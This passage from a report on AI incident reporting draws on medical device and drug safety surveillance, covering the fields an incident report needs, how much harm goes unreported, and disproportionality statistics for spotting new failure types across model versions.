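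A silent update can make it meaningless to rerun a question to check a report. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o quietly. Someone who saved a dangerous answer on 27 April and reran the question on 1 May would have been testing the earlier version, which OpenAI had just restored, so failing to reproduce the answer would not have shown that the report was mistaken. Developers can prevent this by giving each version a dated name and keeping old versions available for testing, much as the catheter company kept samples of each lot. They would also need to record changes to the filters and other software around the model.

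Reruns can show why the adviser gave a wrong answer, but only the mother can say whether she missed her subsidy because of that answer or decided not to apply for some other reason.

### A sample report from the welfare office

The report below assumes that the office kept its logs and that a caseworker found the error in September 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Initial, 18 September 2026 |
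| Reporter | Service manager, county welfare office; contact details supplied |
| Person affected | Case 0412, mother of one; name withheld |
| Dates | Conversation 9 March 2026 (known); error found 14 September 2026 (known) |
| What happened | The adviser added $500 in child disability payments to $2,100 of income and told her that $2,600 was over the limit |
| Correct answer | Income for this purpose is $2,100, below the limit of $2,400; she qualifies |
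| Outcome | She says that she did not apply because of the answer; about $1,800 in subsidy lost (estimated) |
| Model | Version dated 10 February 2026, reached through the developer's API |
| System instructions | Version 14, attached; they do not mention disability payments |
| Tools and documents | One search; the page it fetched was current and included the exclusion (attached) |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 |
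| Transcript | Attached, with names removed |
| Reruns, 16 September | Same model version: 41 of 100 wrong as saved, 38 of 100 with plain instructions |
| Comparable tasks | About 640 questions in March mentioned a child's disability payments (estimated from a keyword search) |
| Suspected cause | Model misreads the exclusion |
| Not known | How many other families received the same answer; staff are checking the logs |

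The developer could start work on this at once. If the office had sent only the first seven rows, the developer would know something had gone wrong but would have to guess where.

### Published templates for AI incidents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three published approaches to reporting and offers its own template. The three approaches come from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

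| Template | How it identifies the system | How it treats the cause |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU database number, batch or serial number, software version | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report |
| OECD | Context of use, degree of autonomy, interaction with other systems | Detailed categories from the start, such as misuse or human error |
| CSET | Technical documents, such as the developer's published description of the model | Detailed categories from the start |
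| Sidhu and colleagues | Model name and version required; tools and autonomy described in free text | Suspected factors at first, with more detail in later reports |

Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. Their own template borrows good practices from medicine. It links first, follow-up and final reports by a common number, and it lets the reporter mark each date or figure as known, estimated or unknown, which serves the same purpose as the device codes for missing information.

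It would still not be enough to reproduce the adviser's error, because it has no field for the transcript, the sampling settings, the retrieved documents or the number of comparable tasks. In separate guidelines on monitoring, Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log inputs, outputs, model versions and settings. A company that followed both would have most of the evidence in its records but leave it out of the report. That may be reasonable for a regulator, which mainly needs to know which incidents to look into, but an engineer at the developer needs the evidence.

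### Reproducing a failure without exposing the people involved

Privacy and confidentiality are good reasons to hesitate before attaching a transcript. The mother's conversation reveals her income and her son's disability, and the office's instructions may be confidential too. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data makes incidents harder to trace, and warn that people can sometimes be identified from data that a company believed it had anonymized.

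Blacking out the sensitive parts may also remove whatever caused the failure. If the office deletes the two amounts from the transcript, the model has nothing to add up and the error disappears. It is better to substitute invented details and run the case again. With an income of $2,050 and disability payments of $480, the correct answer is the same and the mistaken total is still over the limit. If the model gets this version wrong about as often as the original, the office can send it to the developer without revealing anything about the family. The office can also shorten its instructions by removing passages and rerunning the case until only those needed to produce the error are left.

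Some failures depend on an unusual name or a long personal history, so a version with invented details may not trigger them. The operator could then keep the original and run tests that the developer sends, or let a few named investigators see it under a contract. Drug companies already have contracts with their partners for sharing safety information, and the European Medicines Agency expects these to specify who passes it on and how quickly. An operator that has arranged for the developer to keep no data has to save the case itself, since there will be no other copy.

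The reporter's identity also needs protection. Wei and Heim distinguish open reporting from confidential reporting, in which only the recipient knows who sent the report, and anonymous reporting, in which nobody does. Confidential reporting is probably the best default for AI failures, because the developer will often need to ask the reporter for a missing setting or document.

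## How many failures go unreported, and why

Researchers can't measure the reporting fraction from a database of reports alone, because it leaves out the failures that nobody reported. They have to find failures another way, such as by questioning hospital staff or searching patients' records, and then check how many of them led to a report. Suppose a caseworker read a month of the benefits adviser's conversations and found 40 wrong answers about disability payments. If the welfare office had received complaints about two of them, the reporting fraction would be 5%.

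The measured share of failures that get reported depends on how hard researchers look for failures and which ones they count. In medicine, it ranges from about three quarters down to a few in 100,000.

### The 1986 survey of US hospitals

In *Medical Devices* (1986), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to trace device problems from hospitals to the FDA. The problems dated from 1984, when hospitals had no duty to report them and manufacturers had none until December.

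A panel of experts picked ten types of device that were likely to have caused problems, including infusion pumps, replacement heart valves, anaesthesia machines and warmers for newborn babies. GAO sent questionnaires to a representative sample of community hospitals with at least 50 beds, asking staff to describe their most significant problem with one of the ten. If the hospital had reported the problem to an outside organisation, GAO contacted that organisation and then anyone it had passed the report to, continuing until the report reached the FDA or went no further.

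Chelimsky (1987) presented the results to Congress in *Medical Devices*. Of the 2,038 hospitals sent the first questionnaire, 81% returned at least one. GAO estimated from the answers that a survey of every such hospital would have found 1,175 problems, plus or minus 115. About 9% of the problems had injured a patient, most often with a burn, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

Hospitals had reported about 593 of the 1,175 problems, or 51%, to someone outside the hospital. They made 83% of these reports orally. Most were directed to the manufacturer, but more than half of those reached only a regional office, and others went to independent distributors, who had no duty to pass them on. When GAO asked manufacturers to search their central files, they found only 12% of the incidents. The FDA had records of fewer than 1%.

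Serious problems were less likely than minor ones to be reported outside the hospital. Hospitals reported fewer than half of the problems that had injured someone. One problem in the survey involved a patient's death, and the hospital had not told any outside organisation about it.

Whether hospitals stood to gain a repair was a better guide to what they reported. They reported almost twice as often when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device, and least often when they attributed the problem to wear. They also usually took their own steps to prevent a recurrence. GAO concluded that communication may have been good enough to solve problems locally, but did not give the FDA the information it needed to act more broadly. An AI operator that can stop an error by adding a line to its instructions to the model has just as little reason to contact the developer.

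The survey covered ten troublesome kinds of device and relied on each staff member's memory of one problem. Staff chose problems they considered significant, so hospitals had probably reported an even smaller share of other problems.

### After reporting became compulsory

The duty for manufacturers greatly increased reporting. The FDA received about 2,500 reports a year before it took effect and about 18,000 a year in the first three years afterwards, according to another of GAO's *Medical Devices* reports. Even so, GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) records that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. GAO could not determine how many of the others had broken the rule and how many had nothing to report.

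Manufacturers can only report failures they hear about, so in 1986 GAO also recommended that distributors be required to tell manufacturers about failures, and that the FDA look into a voluntary reporting scheme with a representative sample of hospitals. GAO later closed both recommendations as not implemented. Congress instead required hospitals and, for a few years, distributors to report.

Requiring hospitals to report did not close the gap. A 1997 GAO audit compared the death reports that manufacturers and user facilities had sent the FDA for fiscal years 1992 to 1995. User facilities had not reported about 5,000 of the deaths that manufacturers had reported. The law may not have required user facilities to report every one of these deaths, but a few careless hospitals could not account for so many. The comparison also misses deaths that neither group reported.

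GAO partly blamed the FDA, which did not issue its final rule until December 1995 and had done little to teach hospitals about their duty to report. The agency also lacked the capacity to handle every report it received, and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years so that it could keep up with reports of deaths and injuries.

### Estimates for drugs and vaccines

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) provides the best-known figure for drugs. It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and counted how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, so about one reaction in 17 was reported.

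The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate for any particular drug. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the reported share ranged from 2% to 18%, a ninefold difference. Hazell and Shakir included studies regardless of method or setting, and a study that records every bout of nausea will find a smaller fraction reported than one that looks only for liver failure. Across 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median unreported share was 85%. Serious reactions seemed more likely to be reported in general practice, where the median unreported share was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

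The figure is also old. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, suspect that most earlier estimates are out of date because reporting rules and habits have changed. They divided German reports by the number of patients with prescriptions. Reports of non-serious reactions rose from 0.9 per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 9.5 in 2020, and most of the increase came from consumers. The increase followed an EU rule that took full effect in November 2017 and obliged companies to forward all non-serious reports to the EU database. It does not mean that reactions became ten times as common. Reports of serious reactions stayed at about 3 per 10,000 patients until 2020, so there is little sign that doctors and patients became more willing to report them.

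Even drug reactions that are rare, dramatic and often fatal can go mostly unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually a reaction to a drug, large areas of skin die and peel away. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, contacted 22 Canadian burn centres about the years 1995 to 2000. Fourteen of them told the researchers about a total of 250 cases, while Canada's reporting programme had received 25, or 10%. The researchers also estimated 674 cases from hospital discharge records, which would make the share reported 4%. The 10% is probably too high, because the burn centres' total omits patients treated at other hospitals. The 4% is uncertain as well, because the discharge code covers related skin diseases, and the researchers had to estimate that 15.5% of the 4,349 patients under that code had this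 one.

Many adverse reactions are not reported even within the hospital where they occur. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian study of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, of which staff reported 44% to their own hospital's system. Swiss health professionals are legally required to report serious or previously unknown reactions, yet *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites an eight-year study in which they reported only 5% of the hospital admissions caused by drug reactions.

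Some of the highest fractions of cases reported come from vaccines. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues divided the rate of reports per dose in VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, by the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a group of health organisations whose electronic records link vaccinations to later diagnoses. They did this for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

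Their figures for the 2009 swine flu vaccine show how much reporting depends on the reporters' circumstances. The Datalink recorded 6.08 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses. VAERS received 3.35 reports per million for men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, or 55% of the Datalink rate, and 0.93 per million for civilian men of the same ages, or 15%. Miller and colleagues suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the difference, though the military figure rests on only five reports. For anaphylaxis, VAERS captured 76% of cases after the swine flu vaccine, when health authorities were urging doctors to report, and between 13% and 27% after six other vaccines.

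The reference rates can also be imprecise. The highest fraction for Guillain-Barré syndrome, 64% after a vaccine against human papillomavirus, depends on a single case in the Datalink's records of 2.8 million doses. A second case would have cut the fraction to 32%.

*Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues, 2026) covers the Spanish region of Valencia, where health records showed 69 cases of the syndrome within 42 days of a COVID-19 vaccination. The regional drug safety centre had received 19 reports that fitted the same definition, or 28%. It had received reports for 61% of the cases after adenoviral vaccines, such as AstraZeneca's, but only 16% of those after mRNA vaccines, such as Pfizer's. The product information for the adenoviral vaccines came to list the syndrome as a possible rare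 side effect, which probably made doctors quicker to suspect it.

Unequal reporting of this kind distorts comparisons. The health records contain about three times as many cases per dose after adenoviral vaccines as after mRNA vaccines, but the ratio in the reports is about 11. Two AI models could look misleadingly different in the same way if only one of them had been in the news. However, some diagnoses in the Valencian records may be wrong. Only about half of the 69 patients went to hospital, compared with 16 of the 19 in the reports, so the unreported cases were either milder or included some misdiagnoses.

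At the other extreme, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) puts the fraction reported at 0.006% for a glaucoma medicine and 0.004% for artificial tears. The researchers, who work for the manufacturer, compared reports per dose sold in more than a dozen countries with what a few hundred patients in Peru told staff by phone. Some of the doses sold were probably never used, and the patients mentioned only mild reactions, mostly irritated eyes, which hardly anyone would write to a drug company about.

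| Event | Where | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | United States | 68% |
| Bowel obstruction (intussusception) after rotavirus vaccine | United States | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis after seven vaccines | United States | 13–76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after three vaccines | United States | 12–64% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccines | Valencia | 28% |
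| Drug reactions of many kinds | 12 countries | Median 6%, middle half of studies 2–18% |
| Hospital admissions due to drug reactions | Switzerland | 5% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | Canada | 4–10% |
| Rash after measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | United States | Under 1% |
| Mild reactions to two eye medicines | Latin America | 0.004–0.006% |

The fraction of problems that get reported in medicine varies so widely that developers have no typical figure they could use to convert a count of complaints into a failure rate.

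### Reports that arrive late

Manufacturers sometimes take months to report a failure they know about. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined over 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from device manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

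Of the 4.4 million reports, manufacturers sent 71% within the 30 days allowed and 13.6%, or about 600,000, late. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days. BMJ Group's press release for the journal, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a total of more than 1.2 million late reports, but the total is that high only if it includes the reports with missing or invalid dates.

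The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, and infusion pumps and glucose monitors were among the devices with many late reports. Among dated reports, manufacturers were late with 22.4% of those about high-risk devices and 6.9% of those about low-risk ones. Most companies can evidently meet the deadline, so an industry-wide average is a poor guide to any one of them. If one of the three companies had few reports in a given month, an analyst couldn't tell whether its devices were working well or it was reporting late. The study relied on the manufacturers' own dates and could not count reports that they never sent.

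In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Users had noticed the problem and told the manufacturer, and the delay was in the manufacturer's reporting to the FDA.

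### Why people don't report

In 1976 Inman, a drug safety researcher, listed attitudes that keep doctors from reporting. Researchers still use his "seven deadly sins", with later additions, to classify survey answers. Aung and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies of health professionals. Ignorance appeared as a reason for not reporting in 95% of the studies, lethargy in 77%, reluctance to report a mere suspicion in 72% and fear in 24%. These are percentages of studies, so they do not show how many reports each cause prevents.

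Surveys are also poor at detecting the most basic cause of underreporting, failure to notice a reaction, because doctors don't know which reactions they missed. Strobel and colleagues surveyed 1,108 Swiss physicians and pharmacists, and 45% said they had never suspected or diagnosed a drug reaction, though about half of all respondents had been working for 20 years or more. Aung and colleagues estimate that 10% to 17% of hospital patients have a reaction, so many respondents had probably seen one without recognising it. AI operators may well miss even more, though how much more is conjecture. Many do not watch conversations as they happen, and a wrong answer about a subsidy causes no physical symptoms that would reveal it.

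People who notice harm may not connect it with the product. In one survey of physicians cited by Aung and colleagues, 66% gave uncertainty about the cause as a reason for not reporting. GAO found that hospitals were less likely to report a problem they blamed on a user's mistake than one they blamed on the device's design. An AI operator has more ways to blame itself than a hospital does, and it is reasonable to suspect that operators often rewrite their instructions without considering that the model may be at fault.

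Doctors who correctly diagnose a reaction may still not report it if it seems well known or trivial. In the same survey, 76% of the physicians said they would not report a reaction that was already well known, and 71% left out trivial ones. This makes sense for a busy doctor and does little harm to a system designed to find new dangers. But reports can decline as a problem becomes familiar, even if it happens just as often. If a developer published a list of known faults, operators would probably stop reporting the faults on it.

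Reporting also takes work, and 43% of the Swiss respondents found it time-consuming. The median respondent was willing to spend 10 minutes on a report, roughly the least time a standard report takes. The welfare office's sample report, with its reruns and log searches, would take much longer. But an operator's software could fill in the model version, settings and transcript automatically, so reporting an AI failure could take more or less effort than reporting in medicine.

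Many people do not know where to report, or that they can. More than half of the hospital staff in GAO's survey did not know they could report to the FDA. In *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, more than 66% of intensive care nurses at a Saudi hospital had experienced errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys from several countries, which suggest that about 45% of health professionals have come across harm from a device and 17% have reported any. These averages are rough because results differ widely between studies. In *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) found that ignorance was also among patients' reasons for not reporting in 10 of 13 studies.

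An AI end user is likely to find it harder than a patient to know where to report a failure, because a patient can at least read the manufacturer's name on the packet. An operator that rents the model through a cloud company knows the developer's name, but may be unsure whether to tell the developer or the cloud company.

Fear of liability is harder to measure, since people may not admit to it. Among the Swiss respondents, 24% had legal concerns about reporting. Companies also have legal concerns. In the 1990s the FDA wanted device manufacturers to certify every year that they had reported everything they should, but agreed to revise the requirement after the industry objected that it "may raise liability concerns". Fear of lawsuits could explain GAO's finding that hospitals were less likely to report a problem if it had injured someone. But hospitals may also have blamed more of those problems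 on their own staff, or found it easier to talk to a sales representative about a broken machine than about an injured patient.

AI operators have similar reasons to be wary of reporting. A detailed report to the developer would create a dated record that the operator's service had harmed someone and that its staff knew. The welfare office's lawyers might prefer a phone call, or nothing in writing until they had settled with the family. A contract could state, as US device law does, that a report is not an admission of fault, but the medical evidence does not show how much such a clause would reassure people.

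Finally, people lose interest if nothing seems to happen. In GAO's 1997 audit, representatives of manufacturers and user facilities said they didn't know how the FDA used their reports. Patients in Costa and colleagues' review also mentioned the lack of feedback or action from the authorities. Only 3% of the Swiss respondents said they needed no reply. About two thirds wanted an assessment of the severity or likely cause, and nearly as many wanted to know how often others had reported the same reaction. Still, 90% disagreed that reporting is pointless, though people who answer a survey about reporting are probably keener on it than their colleagues.

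A developer could answer faster than any drug regulator, because it could run the operator's saved case within hours and say how often the model got it wrong. Such a reply would probably encourage operators to report again, but that is an inference from what doctors say they want. The surveys did not test whether doctors who got a reply reported more.

### Measures to raise reporting

*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes the controlled trial with the largest effect on reporting, which took place in Israel. Researchers randomly assigned one medical centre to a programme of posters, lectures, online teaching and reminders, and two others to carry on as usual. During the programme, the odds of a report were 74 times as high at the first centre as at the other two (95% confidence interval 21 to 260). The effect then gradually faded.

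The interval is wide, and it does not account for the main weakness of the design, which is that the programme included only one centre. The researchers therefore could not fully separate the effect of the lectures from anything else particular to that centre, such as an enthusiastic head of department. A ratio of 74 is also easier to reach when hardly anyone reported before. Still, both the direction of the effect and its decline are plausible. *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions (ADRs)*, a study of face-to-face training for physicians, also found that the effects were temporary.

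Other trials measured outcomes that are easier to measure than reporting, such as knowledge. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a review of randomised trials, includes one in which 23 pharmacists in Saudi Arabia received an information sheet and 23 others received an unrelated sheet. Three months later, the first group scored 7.67 on a knowledge test and the second 6.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the pharmacists knew more about reporting, and they might still not have reported more.

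Changes in rules and routines have had longer-lasting effects, though they weren't randomly assigned. The 1984 reporting requirement for US manufacturers raised the number of reports about sevenfold, and the increase lasted at least three years. In Germany, non-serious reports were still far above their old level four years after companies had to start forwarding them. Both requirements applied to companies that already had staff to handle complaints. Requirements for individual Swiss doctors and for US hospitals, where reporting competes with patient care, left large gaps in reporting. This suggests that a rule for AI operators would work best if each operator had to name someone whose job included reporting.

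The effect of warranties in GAO's survey suggests a cheaper measure. Hospitals presumably reported more often under a warranty because a report got the device repaired. A developer could likewise reward operators for reporting, for example by refunding the failed tasks or testing the next version of the model on their saved case. With enough operators, it could also run a better trial than the Israeli one. It could make the offer to a random half of them and compare reports per task in the two groups over a year or more, which should be long enough to see whether the effect fades.

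## Detecting a new kind of failure from reports alone

If reporting fractions vary as much as they do in medicine, 20 reports of a failure could represent fewer than 30 failures or more than 300,000. Drug safety analysts therefore use *disproportionality analysis*, which doesn't require knowing the exposure. They check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

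If twice as many people take a drug, it will get roughly twice as many reports of every kind, but the share that mention liver damage will stay about the same. Doctors' general reluctance to report doesn't change that share either, provided it reduces reports of all events by the same proportion.

### The calculation

Suppose a developer has 5,000 reports, 200 of them about a new model version. In 20 of those 200, the model overlooked an exception in a set of rules, as it did with the disability payments. The other 4,800 reports are about older versions, and 100 of them describe the same failure.

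| | Overlooked exception | Any other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| Older versions | c = 100 | d = 4,700 | 4,800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 10% ÷ 2.08% = 4.8

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the odds, meaning reports of this failure divided by reports of all others:

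ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (20/180) ÷ (100/4,700) = 5.2

To get a 95% interval, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ROR, goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converts back:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = 0.256

95% interval = e^(ln 5.22 ± 1.96 × 0.256) = 3.2 to 8.6

The smallest count contributes most of the uncertainty. Here 1/20 is about three quarters of the sum under the square root, so another thousand reports on older versions would hardly narrow the interval.

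*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. An ROR counts as disproportionate if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. A PRR must be at least 2, with at least three reports, and pass a chi-square test. The example meets both sets of criteria. The result is only a statistical flag, and it becomes a signal in the full sense once someone judges that it deserves investigation.

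### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose the developer expects 0.01 reports of a rare failure on a little-used version and receives one. That is 100 times the expected number, but it rests on a single report. An analyst who screens thousands of combinations of failure and version will find many such ratios, and they will make better-supported ones harder to notice.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that each ratio is close to 1 and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. One such measure is the *information component* (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden uses to screen the World Health Organization's database. In its usual form it is

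IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of zero means there are as many reports as expected, and analysts flag a combination if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero. In the example, 120 of all 5,000 reports describe an overlooked exception, so 200 reports should include 4.8 of them. (The PRR is also 4.8, but only by coincidence.) The IC is log₂(20.5 ÷ 5.3), or 1.95, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.9. Without the added halves, the ratio would be 4.2, so they make little difference here. For the single report, they cut the ratio from 100 to 2.9, and the IC's interval extends well below zero.

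The FDA's main algorithm shrinks small counts in a similar way, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. In *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, this kind of measure produced fewer flags than the PRR or ROR.

### What a ratio of 4.8 does not show

Overlooked exceptions make up 4.8 times as large a share of reports for the new version as for the older ones, but the new version may not overlook them more often. Suppose it has run one million tasks and the older versions five million. Reports of overlooked exceptions then arrive at 20 per million tasks for both, while reports of other failures have fallen from 940 per million to 180. If people are equally likely to report failures in both, the new version is no worse with exceptions and much better at everything else, which is why exceptions make up more of its reports. Conversely,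 if a new version failed twice as often at everything, every share would stay the same and no ratio would stand out.

The ratio doesn't identify a cause either. Fifteen of the 20 reports might come from one operator whose own instructions confuse the model. The interval accounts only for chance, and a large screen can still produce many false flags by chance. A developer that checks 40 versions for 200 kinds of failure makes 8,000 comparisons. If none of them involved a real difference, about 2.5% could still pass the ROR test, producing up to 200 false flags. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which did not deal adequately with this problem.

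### Tests against known drug reactions

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested the reporting odds ratio (ROR) and the information component (IC) on 399 drug-event pairs, using the WHO database, which then held more than 21 million reports. Earlier research had classified 165 of the pairs as real reactions and 234 as false ones. The events were heart attacks, bleeding in the gut, and acute kidney and liver injury.

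The ROR flagged 64% of the real reactions and 7% of the false ones. The IC did almost exactly as well, missing 60 real reactions where the ROR missed 59. The choice of reports made far more difference than the choice of formula:

| Reports analysed with the ROR | Real reactions missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that name the drug as a suspect | 36% | 7% |
| Only those from the first five years after approval | 60% | 3% |
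| Compared only with drugs of the same therapeutic group | 52% | 17% |
| Including drugs the patient was taking that nobody suspected | 24% | 38% |

The five-year analysis missed so many partly because half the pairs had too few reports to calculate a ratio. Khouri and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis, and almost 60% of the pairs were flagged in only some of them, so an analyst who wants a positive result can usually find a version that gives one. Real reactions were typically flagged in five of the seven versions and false ones in none, so analysts should run several versions and trust flags that appear in most of them.

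These figures probably overstate how well the method would perform in routine use, because 41% of the pairs in the test were real. If only 20 of 1,000 combinations were real, the same method would flag about 13 of them along with 72 false ones, so about 15% of the flags would be worth pursuing. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* adds that people report established reactions differently from emerging ones, so success in detecting established reactions may not carry over to emerging ones.

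Flags that survive expert review have a better record. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019 from its drug database, FAERS. (The FDA moved the data to a new system, AEMS, in March 2026.) The FDA had resolved 413 of the signals, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, usually a label change. It published a median of 48 signals a year, so these must be a small selection from all the statistical flags. A new warning also doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Relevant published research existed for 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of them.

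### Publicity, new products and masking

News about a danger prompts people to report it. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown also rose for other drugs in its class. The GPT-4o episode could similarly have made people quicker to complain of flattery from any chatbot. An analyst can check for this effect by recalculating the ratio each week. If it jumps after a news story rather than a release, publicity is the likelier explanation. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies found less distortion from publicity than earlier ones did.

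Reports on some drugs peak in about the first 18 months after approval. An equal rise in every kind of report would not matter, because each kind's share would stay the same, but people may report different things about a new product. For example, early users of an AI model might report every oddity, while users of an older model might no longer mention its familiar faults.

One large problem can also mask another. Suppose an outage brings in 800 more reports on the new version, all about lost connections. Overlooked exceptions now make up 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, which is slightly below the share for older versions, so the flag disappears although nobody has fixed the fault. Reports on older versions can also cause masking. If 1,500 people reported that an older version overlooked exceptions, the share for older versions would rise to 25%, and the new version's 10% would look low by comparison.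 Analysts can correct for this by repeating the calculation without the outage reports or without that older version.

Duplicate reports can cause false alarms, and they can also hide a real problem when they concern other events, because they reduce the problem's share of all reports. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, an analysis of FAERS, removed 3.4 million of 21.6 million records as duplicates.

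### Which reports to compare a model with

Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database, then adding narrower comparisons, chosen in advance, to deal with particular biases. A developer could first compare a new version with all its other versions, as in the example. The most useful narrower comparison would probably be with the previous version, in the same kind of product and over the same number of weeks after launch.

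The kind of product matters because operators may choose different versions for different work. Suppose all the reports of overlooked exceptions come from products that apply eligibility rules. These products account for 80 of the new version's 200 reports but only 400 of the 4,800 on older versions. Within this group, overlooked exceptions make up 20 of the 80 reports on the new version and 100 of the 400 on older versions, or 25% in both cases. The ratio falls from 4.8 to 1, and the original flag reflected only that more welfare offices and insurers had adopted the new version.

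The way people report should also be similar across the sets of reports being compared. Dubrall and colleagues note that consumers sent in about half of Germany's drug reports from 2018 to 2021, and that about 87% of those were non-serious. If a developer added a one-click complaint button when it launched a model, trivial complaints would make up a larger share of that model's reports, and serious failures would seem to have become less important.

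Narrow comparisons also have risks, as the poor results within therapeutic groups show. A cancer drug that damages the heart may not stand out among other cancer drugs, because many of them do the same. Similarly, if every version of a developer's model overlooks exceptions, comparing the versions with each other won't reveal the problem. Comparing them with other developers' models might, but that would require a database that several companies' operators report to. It would still be a poor way to rank the companies, because their customers may differ in what they use the models for and how readily they complain.

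### Mass-produced analyses

Anyone can download FAERS data and calculate thousands of ratios. About 100 studies did so in 2021 and about 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of them in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers, and in July 2025 stopped considering uninvited ones. The publisher Frontiers now requires authors to validate such findings with independent data.

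Charles Khouri, who led the test on the WHO database, told Retraction Watch that many of the papers have no research question. One linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a disease doctors prescribe it to treat. Khouri worries that such papers lead patients to stop taking drugs they need. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) lists FAERS among nine health datasets that appear to be used by paper mills, businesses that produce papers in bulk. In 2025, researchers published 11,577 more papers using these datasets than expected from earlier trends, a surge that Spick and colleagues attribute partly to AI-assisted writing. The method can still be valuable. Researchers used it to find a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer, which further studies supported.

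The READUS-PV guideline is meant to improve how researchers report disproportionality analyses. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) developed it with a panel of 34 experts and present it in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*. They did so because over 75% of published analyses left out details needed to repeat them, and more than two thirds overinterpreted or misinterpreted their results. Under its 32 recommendations, researchers should justify their comparison group, give their threshold, present all the additional analyses they ran, and state that the method can't prove causation or measure incidence. A study can follow every recommendation and still be pointless. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the guideline's practical value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests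 it.

A public database of AI failures would be just as easy to mine. The FDA withholds the written accounts of cases to protect patients' privacy, so outsiders can count reports but have to request the accounts to read them. An AI database that withheld transcripts would have the same weakness.

### When one report is enough

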